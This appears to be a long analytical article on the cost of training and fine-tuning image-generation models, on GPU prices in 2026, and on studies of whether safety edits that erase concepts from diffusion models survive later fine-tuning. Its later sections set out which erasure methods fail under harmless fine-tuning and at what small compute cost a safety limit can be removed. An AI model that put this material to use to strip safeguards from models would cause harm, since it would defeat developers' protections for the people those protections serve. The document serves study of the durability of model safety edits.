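PRX cost less than Sehwag and colleagues' run, about $1,500 against $1,890, only because its GPU-hours were priced lower. At $2 per GPU-hour, PRX would have cost $1,536 and Sehwag and colleagues' run about $1,000. At $3.75, they would have cost $2,880 and $1,890. PRX used about 50% more GPU-hours and produced images with four times as many pixels.

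Photoroom reports that those pictures still show glitches in textures and occasional strange anatomy, and that results on very hard prompts are unreliable. The company blames too little training and too little variety in the training pictures, and expects the same recipe to improve with more of both. According to ITBusinessNet's *Launched at NVIDIA GTC* (2026), the version Photoroom released trained for about 15 days on 32 cards of the same generation, or some 11,500 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $23,000, fifteen times the cost of the one-day run.

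Smaller models have lowered the minimum price further. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 206 million parameters on one RTX 4090 in 161 hours, which would have cost $53.20 at the rental price of $0.33 per hour. The model scored 0.609 on GenEval, well above Sehwag and colleagues' 0.46, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Sehwag and colleagues list Stable Diffusion XL at 0.55, while Rodrigo González and colleagues list it at 0.406.

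A model that draws only one kind of thing can cost even less to train. *MiniDog* (2026), a teaching project, takes about an hour on four older consumer graphics cards to train a model that draws only dog breeds. That is close to the GPU-hours of an ordinary fine-tune.

### What the headline figures leave out

All these totals cover the GPU hours spent adjusting the new network's weights. Others had already done and paid for much of the remaining work.

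"From scratch" usually describes only the denoising network. Sehwag and colleagues took their compressor from Stable Diffusion XL and their text encoder from an existing model, and their $1,890 excludes the cost of running both over the training data. Rodrigo González and colleagues include the compression, which took 12 hours and cost $4, but their compressor came from FLUX.2. PRX needs no compressor, but it needs a text encoder and DINOv3. These parts are free to download, but a budget of $53 or $1,500 is possible only because other organisations have spent much more and published the results.

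Captions are another large expense. For *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a strong open model on 168 million pictures from public collections and used a 30-billion-parameter language model to caption each one. At ten captions per second per GPU, this would take about 4,700 GPU-hours, six times as many as the whole PRX run. Here too, teams can save money by reusing earlier work. Rodrigo González and colleagues took their captions from the *i1* project.

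Microsoft's Lens shows how detailed captions can replace some computing. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft Research's Lens proves detailed captions matter more than raw scale*, the model needed about a fifth of the pre-training computing of Z-Image, a comparable model from Alibaba, but it learned from 800 million captions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written, averaging about 100 words each. At a tenth of a cent each, these captions would cost $800,000, while a fifth of Z-Image's pre-training would cost about $116,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Microsoft's actual captioning bill may have been quite different, but a comparison based only on GPU-hours would not include it.

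Developers run experiments before the final training run, and the cost of those experiments varies widely. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's small image model in *HobbyLM* (2026) cost about $300 for the main run and $445 with all experiments included. Zeng and colleagues ran more than 300 experiments, which used over 700,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, before they trained the final version of *i1*. Rodrigo González and colleagues estimate that the final run took 90,600 chip-hours and cost $380,000. The two counts are for different kinds of TPU, so the comparison is rough, but the experiments clearly used several times as much computing as the final run. People who copy the published recipe can skip most of the experiments.

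Mistakes and breakdowns also raise the cost. MosaicML's actual run cost about $6,000 more than its later estimate for pure training, which leaves out evaluation and restarts after hardware failures. Photoroom discovered that it had stored its network's weights at too low a precision for a while, and in a controlled test this error worsened FID from 18.2 to 21.9. Such an error makes the pictures worse without crashing the run, and Photoroom warns that finding the cause can take days.

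None of the budgets includes salaries. An engineer who costs $10,000 a month to employ costs as much as the PRX run in less than a week. The Decoder suggested in 2022 that staff and data were probably the real cost of developing an image model. Computing costs have fallen since then, which makes this even more likely for small runs.

### The budget of a leading open model

Developers of leading open models rarely publish what they spent on training. Alibaba did for Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model it released in late 2025. *Z-Image* (2025) reports a total of 314,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or $628,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Training on small images took 147,500 of those hours, training on larger images and image editing took 142,500, and final refinement took 24,000.

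Several models lie between this and the one-day PRX run. *Know, then Draw* (2026) reports about 6,600 H100-hours. Chopra and Chopra (2026), in *Training a Text-to-Image Model for $21K*, describe a 2-billion-parameter model from their company, Linum. The model processed 660 million images, and its main training took 8,139 H100-hours, according to DonanımHaber's *İki araştırmacı, sadece 21 bin dolar bütçeyle görsel üreten yapay zekâ geliştirdi*.

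All the runs in this table used cards of the same generation, so their GPU-hours are roughly comparable.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Compared with PRX in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | About 500 | $1,000 | 0.7 times |
| PRX, one-day run | 768 | $1,536 | 1 |
| *Know, then Draw* | 6,600 | $13,200 | 9 times |
| Linum, main training | 8,139 | $16,300 | 11 times |
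| PRX, released version | About 11,500 | $23,000 | 15 times |
| Z-Image | 314,000 | $628,000 | 409 times |

Better methods have made it much cheaper to reach a given level of quality, but the leading developers have used them to build better models instead of spending less. Z-Image cost about as much to train as the first Stable Diffusion did three years earlier. If an H800 trains as fast as an H100, Z-Image used about five times as much computing.

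Linum's results suggest that methods are still improving quickly. *Pyramid-JiT* (Chopra and Chopra, 2026) reports that the company's new design matched the quality of its previous model after processing one eleventh as many pictures. It also trained in less than a quarter of the GPU-hours while producing pictures with four times as many pixels. The comparison covers only Linum's own models, and the new one still renders text in pictures poorly.

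Alibaba also had data that small teams lack. *Z-Image* describes drawing on large internal collections of copyrighted pictures. The company trained its own models to caption them, score their quality and detect sexual content, and professional annotators labelled pictures for visual appeal. Searching a billion items for near-duplicates takes eight H800s about eight hours, or $128 at the same hourly rate. Collecting a billion useful pictures is much harder, and the $628,000 does not include the cost of doing so.

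The low-budget teams avoid this problem by training on the output of other image models. Alibaba filtered AI-generated pictures out of its data, and *Z-Image* argues that relying on them could cause errors to accumulate, make a new model's pictures more alike and keep it from surpassing the models that made them. Photoroom's finding about artificial textures supports part of this. But *i1* included synthetic collections in its training data and still did well, so the objection probably applies more to models trained almost entirely on such images.

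### Replacing a filtered model

An individual can now train an image model from scratch, but it will be a weak one. For between $50 and $2,000 in computing, a person with the right skills could follow a published recipe and get roughly the quality of early Stable Diffusion, perhaps with images that follow the prompt more closely. Even *MiniDog*, which is for beginners, assumes university-level linear algebra, calculus, probability and deep learning. With around $20,000 and months of their own time, two experienced people could train a larger model with obvious weaknesses. Matching a leading open model would take hundreds of thousands of dollars and a collection of pictures that no individual is likely to have.

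Even a new model would learn pottery only if the potter supplied pictures of it, and borrowed data can have the same gap she was trying to fix. Pictures from another company's image generator, for instance, rarely show anything the company blocks. She would have to find the pottery pictures herself, along with millions of captioned pictures of everything else.

If she has the pottery pictures, though, she can fine-tune an existing model on them. Teaching a model a new glaze takes about one GPU-hour. Missing pottery might prove much harder to teach, but fine-tuning could take far longer than that and still use less compute than training a new model. A long fine-tune of FLUX.1-dev in *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) took an estimated 14 to 21 hours on a single workstation card, less than 3% of the GPU-hours in the one-day PRX run.

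Even if a developer made fine-tuning extremely expensive, nobody would have to spend more on removing a safety limit than it costs to train a new model of similar quality. For a model at the level of early Stable Diffusion, that cost has fallen from hundreds of thousands of dollars to about a thousand dollars in computing. For a model like Z-Image, it is still above half a million dollars.

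## The price of buying or renting the hardware

The price of about $1,500 for Photoroom's one-day PRX run assumes $2 per GPU-hour. By September 2026, renting the same type of GPU cost more than twice that. Computing has become much cheaper over the past two decades, but in 2026 the prices of both graphics cards and rented GPUs rose. The increase adds cents to the cost of a small fine-tune and can add hundreds of thousands of dollars to the cost of training a leading model.

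### The long-run trend

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, compared 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It found that the computing power a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine learning. Its later estimate for chips that data centres bought from 2023 to 2025 is a doubling every 1.7 years.

The recent gain in performance per dollar came mostly from new chips, which increased in speed much more than in price. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. Price cuts on existing chips contributed very little. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%.

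These figures are a poor guide to what a hobbyist pays. The newer estimate uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real training rarely reaches, and it covers chips that companies buy in bulk. It also ends in December 2025, just before prices rose sharply.

### Graphics cards in 2026

The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, launched in 2025 at $1,999. The cheapest one in the United States cost $2,250 in September 2025 and $5,000 a year later (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). By mid-September 2026, US online retailers had run out, and resellers asked up to $9,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). In mid-November, the retailer Newegg had it back in stock from $6,599 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*).

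Prices of cheaper cards rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months across ten countries. The site records the lowest price in each country for a card in stock, so many buyers pay more.

The table combines US prices from TechSpot's August survey (2026) with later ones. The latest RTX 5070 price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (2026), and the latest RTX 5070 Ti price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026). The RTX 5080 price comes from Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026).

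| Card | Memory | Launch price | February 2026 | August 2026 | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $550 | $800 | $840 (late November) |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $500 | $730 | $761 (early September) |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,379, or $1,199 in one sale (late November) |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,400 | $1,550 | $2,000 (late October) |
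| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $3,500 | $4,900 | $6,599 (mid-November) |

A dollar spent on an RTX 5090 now buys less than a third of the computing it bought at launch. That decline cancels a little over four years of progress at Epoch AI's long-run rate, compared with about a year and a half for the RTX 5070.

Many guides to training larger models recommend a card with 24 GB of memory, but no card in NVIDIA's current desktop gaming range has that amount, so buyers have to look for older cards such as the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) reports that older cards are often hard to find new and that third-party sellers account for most listings. A 4090 in good condition probably costs more than a 5080 and less than a 5090, but it has no dependable retail price.

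### The memory shortage

Graphics cards need fast memory chips, and Stockton attributes the price rises to memory makers diverting production to AI data centres. The price of ordinary computer memory rose 500% in the year to September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, NVIDIA raised the price of the kits that companies such as Asus and MSI build into finished cards, reportedly by as much as 30%. Windows Central's *I discovered it's cheaper to buy an entire pre-built RTX 5090* (2026) attributes the August price rises in shops to that increase.

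Prices have generally risen more for cards with more memory, which supports this explanation. In August, TechSpot found that NVIDIA cards with 8 GB cost roughly $120 to $150 more than at launch, the 12 GB card $250 more, and two of the 16 GB cards about $300 more. The site had earlier estimated that a tripling of memory prices would add at least $250 to the price of a 16 GB card. But the RTX 5080, which also has 16 GB, was $550 above its launch price, so memory costs can't explain the whole increase. TechSpot attributes the very high price of the RTX 5090 largely to demand for its AI performance and its 32 GB of memory.

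This kind of shortage is particularly bad for people who want to train models, because it raises the price of memory, which is what they need most. The 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti cost 13% more than the 8 GB version at launch and about 50% more by August.

AMD's cards have risen less in price. TechSpot found the 16 GB RX 9070 at $630 in August, up from $549 at launch. But much of the software for training image models works best on NVIDIA cards, so a beginner who buys AMD may save money but need more hours for setup.

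Tom's Hardware's *Best Cyber Monday 2026 gaming GPU deals* (2026) warned that GPU prices might not fall further for years. Shorter-term predictions have been less reliable. In early November, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 to cost $3,000* reported a rumour that one manufacturer would raise the price of the RTX 5070 Ti, then at least $1,400, by up to $600. Two weeks later, a large retailer was selling a 5070 Ti for $1,199.

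### Hourly rents

Rents for data-centre cards have fluctuated much more than purchase prices. When the H100 arrived in 2023, it rented for about $4.70 an hour and soon for more than $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. Cloud companies then bought so many that rents fell to about $2 in 2024. Rents kept falling through most of 2025. IntuitionLabs (2025) reported that Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% that June and that the cheapest marketplaces charged $1.49.

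The rent on a one-year H100 contract hit a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By then, customers had booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September. On 7 September, the H100 rented for $3.28, up 22% in a month, and the newer H200 for $4.56, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, which uses data from the trading platform Ornn.

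Estimates of the hourly price of renting an H100 differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 and its H200 rate from $4.50 to $5.40, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Someone renting an H100 in late 2026 will probably pay around $3 an hour, but the price could be well above or below that.

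Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that prices have risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. Given September's price of $4.56, an H200 would have cost about $1.75 in January, so Photoroom's $2 was realistic early in the year.

Consumer cards are still cheap to rent. In 2026, Batifol put an RTX 4090 at about $0.50 an hour, and Rodrigo González and colleagues used $0.33. In early September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed some much lower listings, with a 4090 from $0.06 and an RTX 5090 from $0.14. But it also showed an H100 from $0.16, about a twentieth of the market rate that week, so users probably can't count on its lowest prices.

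There is less evidence on whether rents for gaming cards are rising or falling. The closest card in Asianet Newsable's figures is the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation model, whose rent rose by about 65%. If the 4090's rent rose by the same percentage, it would go from $0.50 to about $0.83 an hour.

### When buying pays off

The simplest way to compare buying with renting is to divide the price of a card by the hourly rent. A fuller version takes account of electricity and resale:

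$$\text{break-even hours}=\frac{P-V}{r-e}$$

Here $P$ is the card's purchase price, $V$ is its resale price, $r$ is the hourly rent, and $e$ is the cost of electricity for an hour of training at home. The owner pays for electricity and the renter doesn't, which delays the break-even point, but reselling the card makes it come sooner.

The next table compares buying each of the first three cards with renting a 4090 at $0.50 an hour. The RTX 5090 is faster, so the table compares it with an assumed rent of $1 an hour. The assumed electricity price is $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and the assumed power draw of the whole computer is 0.4 kilowatts with the first three cards and 0.7 with the 5090.

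| Card | Price | Hours, price divided by rent | Hours with electricity | Hours with electricity, if the card resells for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | $840 | 1,680 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| RTX 5070 Ti (16 GB) | $1,379 | 2,760 | 3,280 | 1,640 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | $2,000 | 4,000 | 4,760 | 2,380 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $6,599 | 6,600 | 7,670 | 3,840 |

Even in the most favourable case, someone who trained for an hour every day would need almost three years to recover the cost of the card. The potter with her glazes needs perhaps ten hours in total, so buying a card would make no sense for her. The comparison also favours the first three cards, because it ignores the fact that the rented 4090 has more memory than any of them.

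The buyer also needs a computer for the card. GamesRadar+'s *The best Black Friday deal on an RTX 5070 Ti rig* lists a complete PC with a 16 GB card for $2,800, enough to rent a 4090 for 5,600 hours. Buying a whole computer is sometimes the better deal, because large manufacturers buy their parts in advance at lower prices. In August, Windows Central found an HP desktop with an RTX 5090 for $4,390, when the cheapest 5090 alone cost $4,800.

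Resale value is the hardest part to predict. Someone who bought a 5090 for $2,250 in September 2025 could probably have trained on it for a year and then sold it at a profit. Someone who pays $6,599 now risks selling at a loss. If the shortage ended and the card resold for its launch price of $1,999, the owner would need to train for about 5,350 hours before buying became cheaper than renting.

At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, renting an H100 costs as much as buying one for $26,000 after about 9,500 hours, or 13 months of continuous use. At the price a year earlier, $1.70 an hour, it would have taken 21 months. Neither figure includes electricity or the server around the card. A company that trains models all year might buy, but renting is much cheaper for a single run that lasts a day or a week.

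### How much the price matters at each level of effort

Downloading a model that someone else has already altered takes no training, so GPU rent doesn't affect its cost. For the other routes, the effect of a higher rent depends on the number of GPU-hours. The next table shows the effect of doubling the rent from $0.50 an hour for LoRA training on a 4090 and from $2 an hour for everything else.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost after rents double |
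|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA on a small model | 1 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Ten attempts at it | 10 | $5 | $10 |
| Full fine-tuning of a 9-billion-parameter model for a week | 336 | $672 | $1,344 |
| PRX, one-day run | 768 | $1,536 | $3,072 |
| PRX, released version | About 11,500 | $23,000 | $46,000 |
| Z-Image | 314,000 | $628,000 | $1,256,000 |

Doubling GPU rental prices would add 50 cents to the cost of a one-hour fine-tune and about $1,500 to the cost of the one-day PRX run. If prices rose tenfold, a one-hour LoRA fine-tune would still cost only $5. Higher hardware prices therefore do almost nothing to protect a safety limit that a short fine-tune can remove. They would matter more for a limit that took hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours to remove.

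Higher rents have already made the larger runs more expensive. At September's H200 rent of $4.56 per GPU-hour, the one-day PRX run would have cost about $3,500. At October's H100 rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour, training Z-Image would have cost $860,000 instead of $628,000.

### Three different kinds of falling cost

"Training is getting cheaper" can mean that the hardware costs less, the job needs less memory, or it takes fewer hours. These can move in opposite directions, as they did in 2026.

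The number of GPU hours can greatly change the cost of training. Stable Diffusion's founder reported that the first version cost $600,000 to train. Sehwag and colleagues' model, which is of roughly similar quality, would cost $1,370 at October's H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, about 440 times less.

Their 500 hours on H100s correspond to about 1,250 on the slower A100s, 120 times fewer than Stable Diffusion took. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of just under 4 in the fall in cost, or less than 2 if Stable Diffusion cost $300,000, as Clark reported. Either way, most of the fall came from better methods, which still reduce the amount of computing needed when rents rise.

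The amount of memory that training requires determines which card a person needs. For FLUX.1-dev, quantisation cut the memory for LoRA training from 26 GB to about 9 GB. Among NVIDIA's current gaming cards, that means an RTX 5070 at $840 is enough, instead of an RTX 5090 at $6,599. Quantisation therefore saves the buyer more than $5,700, whereas the shortage has added less than $300 to the price of the RTX 5070.

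Memory requirements don't always fall, however, because developers also release larger models. The full-sized FLUX.2, for example, needs much more memory than its predecessor. Fine-tuning the largest open model may therefore have become more expensive, even though fine-tuning a smaller and equally good model has become cheaper.

### Who is still shut out

For most people in rich countries, computing for a small fine-tune costs less than a cup of coffee. The people who can't do it usually lack access to a suitable machine. Someone without a good graphics card has to rent one, which normally requires an account with a company that serves their country and a payment method it accepts. A teenager without a bank card or someone in a country under sanctions might not have these. Google's free Colab service helps some of them, though its card is much slower than a 4090.

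Card prices have also risen faster in some countries than in others. TechSpot found that the cheapest 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti in India rose from ₹59,800 in July to ₹82,000 in August, an increase of 37%, compared with 28% in the United States and 8% in Brazil.

A used card costs less than a new one, but used prices tend to rise with new ones, and an old card may come without a warranty. Many people already have a suitable card because they bought one with 12 GB for gaming before prices rose. That is the minimum for training a LoRA on the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein]. Under the break-even table's assumptions, an hour of training costs them about 8 cents in electricity.

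## Whether edits to a finished model survive fine-tuning

An edit to a model's weights makes a safety limit expensive to remove only if the edit survives fine-tuning. If training on harmless pictures undoes the edit, removing the limit takes about as much time and money as any other small fine-tune, which can be an hour and 50 cents, and the user may do it without noticing. Since 2024, researchers have tested more than a dozen editing methods by fine-tuning the edited models. Many of the edits weakened or disappeared, but a few held up well.

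### Erasing a subject

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop drawing golf balls. Concept erasure usually combines a loss that pushes the model away from the subject with a term that protects everything else. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, write out the typical form for edits to cross-attention, the part of the network where the prompt influences the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta W)=\lVert (W+\Delta W)(c_E-c_T)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \Delta W\,C_P\rVert^2$$

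Here $W$ is a matrix that processes the text vectors, and $\Delta W$ is the developer's change to it. The vector $c_E$ represents "golf ball", and $c_T$ represents a harmless replacement, such as "ball". The first term reaches zero when the edited matrix gives the same output for both phrases, so that a request for a golf ball produces some other kind of ball. $C_P$ collects the vectors of phrases that should keep working, and the second term grows if the edit changes their output. The developer balances the two terms with $\lambda$, since too small a value damages other pictures and too large a value leaves the model able to draw golf balls.

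The formula is simple enough that a computer can solve for the best $\Delta W$ directly, without training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), one of the most widely tested methods, works this way.

Another common method, ESD, trains the model instead. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the noise prediction that ESD uses as its target:

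$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,p)-\hat\epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $p$ ("golf ball") and once with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. The difference in brackets is the prompt's effect, which normally steers the picture towards a golf ball. ESD trains the edited model to steer in the opposite direction, by an amount that $\eta$ controls.

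Some subjects are harder to erase than others. With HOSE, which allows only changes that barely affect the protected phrases, Wei and colleagues cut detection of parachutes by 97% and of churches by 90%, but of cassette players by only 56%. They think the model represents cassette players much like other electronic devices, which makes it hard to remove one without the rest.

### A cut link can leave the knowledge behind

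Editing a model so that "golf ball" produces the same output as "ball" changes how the model responds to the phrase, but not necessarily the parts of the network that can draw a dimpled white sphere.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between steering a model around a subject and destroying its ability to draw it. A model edited in either way draws something else when asked for the subject, such as a golf ball, but their tests suggest that the editing methods UCE and ESD mostly steer the model around it.

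Edits that destroy a model's knowledge of a subject do more damage to its pictures of other subjects than edits that leave more of that knowledge in place. A classifier recognised unrelated subjects in 52% of the pictures after gradient ascent, a method that directly makes the subject less likely, and in 75% after UCE. A developer who wants the model to stay useful therefore has a reason to choose the less destructive kind of edit.

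In the experiments, such edits don't consistently fail soonest under fine-tuning, even though the training only has to restore a link. UCE, which changes only the link, is one of the most durable methods.

### What harmless fine-tuning does

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) calls the return of erased subjects "concept resurgence". The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the edited models on randomly chosen pictures that left out the erased subject. For version 1.4, the table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which an automatic check found the erased material. The erased objects were cars, ships and birds.

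| Method | Objects, before | Objects, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0 | 36.7 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| SHS | 39.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 13.3 | 40.3 | 84.8 |
| ESD | 19.2 | 99.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| SalUn | 83.1 | 91.3 | 0 | 10.0 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| SDD | 0 | 35.5 | 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| MACE | 4.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
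| UCE | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

EraseDiff had removed the objects almost completely, but fine-tuning almost fully restored them. UCE's edits barely changed. In the last two columns, though, fine-tuning had little of UCE's edit to undo, because 65% of its pictures were already unsafe. UCE works best on a subject tied to a particular word, such as a name, and "unsafe" covers many things that share no single word. SDD has no result for unsafe content because the edit left the model unable to draw anything.

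The fine-tuning pictures were more closely related to the erased concepts than "unrelated" suggests. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs of other celebrities. With ESD, recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 14% to 95%. Fine-tuning on landscapes might have had less effect.

An erased subject can also reappear when the prompt asks for something else. One model had been edited to remove several objects, including cars but not aeroplanes. After fine-tuning, it produced a car when prompted for an aeroplane. Four of the seven methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one test.

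Aladawi and colleagues measured how many pictures it takes to revive a subject erased from a model. They fine-tuned edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on up to 500 pictures of other subjects, some closely related to the erased one. They counted a subject as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of the generated pictures and those pictures matched its name almost as well as the original model's did.

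ESD comes in two versions, one much more durable than the other. With the version that changes the weights outside cross-attention, golf balls returned after 50 pictures, and Van Gogh's style returned later in the run. With the version that changes only cross-attention, golf balls took about four times as long to return, and Van Gogh's style never did. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as the less durable version, and so works directly against it. They say golf balls returned more easily than Van Gogh's style because the network stores a golf ball in a fairly compact set of weights, while a painting style is spread across many layers that all have to recover together.

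Edits made with Receler, which inserts small components into the network, survived fine-tuning for both Van Gogh and golf balls. UCE's erasure of Van Gogh also survived, but UCE had failed to erase golf balls even before fine-tuning, when 80% were still recognisable.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that erased subjects reappear after fine-tuning on general or unrelated material. Li and colleagues, who designed their own method to resist fine-tuning, report that earlier safety edits largely fail even after fine-tuning on entirely harmless pictures. Someone trying to undo an edit can probably do it even faster, although none of these studies compares the speed of deliberate and accidental removal.

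### Human ratings of edited models

Most of this evidence comes from automatic classifiers. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the pictures instead, because they found that detectors often miss harmful content. They used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev, and then fine-tuned the edited models on anime pictures. For Stable Diffusion, they compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and its variant DoRA.

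The raters saw one picture for each of 50 prompts that a standard test set labels as unsafe. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.717, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A black picture means Stable Diffusion's built-in filter blocked the result.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
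| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, original | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Edited | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The number of unsafe pictures rose in every case, but the filter may account for some of the increase. After full fine-tuning, unsafe pictures rose from 2 to 8 while black pictures fell from 7 to 0. If the filter had been hiding unsafe pictures and stopped recognising them once they looked like anime, the edit itself may have lost very little of its effect. Unsafe and black pictures together total 9 for the edited model, 8 after full fine-tuning, 5 after DoRA and 15 after LoRA, so only LoRA clearly made things worse by that count. The FLUX comparison has no black pictures, but its difference of four in 50 could easily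 be chance.

He and colleagues conclude that edits generally fail to persist and that DoRA reverses them most strongly. The ratings don't support the claim about DoRA, because it left fewer unsafe pictures than the other two methods. Their test of gender stereotypes also suggests a milder conclusion, since most of the correction survived on average. Their measure of imbalance across six professions averaged 0.77 in the original model, 0.55 after editing, and between 0.49 and 0.61 after fine-tuning. Individual professions shifted more. For "CEO", full fine-tuning raised the figure from 0.50 to 0.70, compared with 0.88 in the original.

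### The SPQR benchmark

Alam and colleagues built the SPQR benchmark around what they call an unintentional attacker, a person or company that fine-tunes a safety-edited model in the ordinary way on harmless pictures, without knowing what the developer erased or wanting to restore it. A business that adapts a model to its customers' tastes would be an example.

The benchmark scores each method on safety, prompt adherence, picture quality and robustness, and combines the four into one number with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Robustness depends on how harmful the model's pictures are before and after fine-tuning:

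$$R=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\Delta_h)},\qquad \Delta_h=h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}}$$

If harmfulness doesn't change, $\Delta_h$ is zero and the score is 0.5. A score above 0.5 means the model became safer during fine-tuning, and a score below 0.5 means it became more harmful.

The published scores don't quite fit this formula. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 100, and the method SalUn starts at 0.2. Its robustness score of 1.000 after LoRA would require harmfulness to fall by more than seven points, which is impossible from 0.2. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking methods than for measuring how much safety each one lost. Alam and colleagues also advise reading their combined score as a ranking.

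The study tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns of scores come from fine-tuning on everyday photographs with English captions. The last two come from full fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, and on a mixture of artistic and medical images.

| Method | Full fine-tuning | Cross-attention only | LoRA | Full, other languages | Full, art and medicine |
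|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.502 | 0.865 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 | 0.464 | 0.822 |
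| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

RECE, which builds on UCE, ranked first or close to first in almost every test. Fine-tuning on captions in other languages weakened most edits more than fine-tuning on English captions did, and ESD's score fell from 0.684 to 0.291.

LoRA usually disturbed the sturdier edits less than full fine-tuning. Six methods scored higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, RECE scored the same, and four scored lower. Two of those four, AdvUnlearn and FMN, did badly regardless of the training. UCE was the main exception among the durable methods. In He and colleagues' ratings, too, a UCE-edited model produced more unsafe pictures after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues found no sign that erased concepts returned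 when they used LoRA after UCE.

Alam and colleagues say LoRA has a milder effect because it is small and can change the model in only a few directions, which are unlikely to be the ones that hold the safety edit. UCE's score dropped from 0.923 to 0.671 when they gave LoRA four times as many parameters to train, which supports this explanation. But their LoRA runs also made far fewer passes through the pictures than their full fine-tuning runs, so less training may explain part of the difference.

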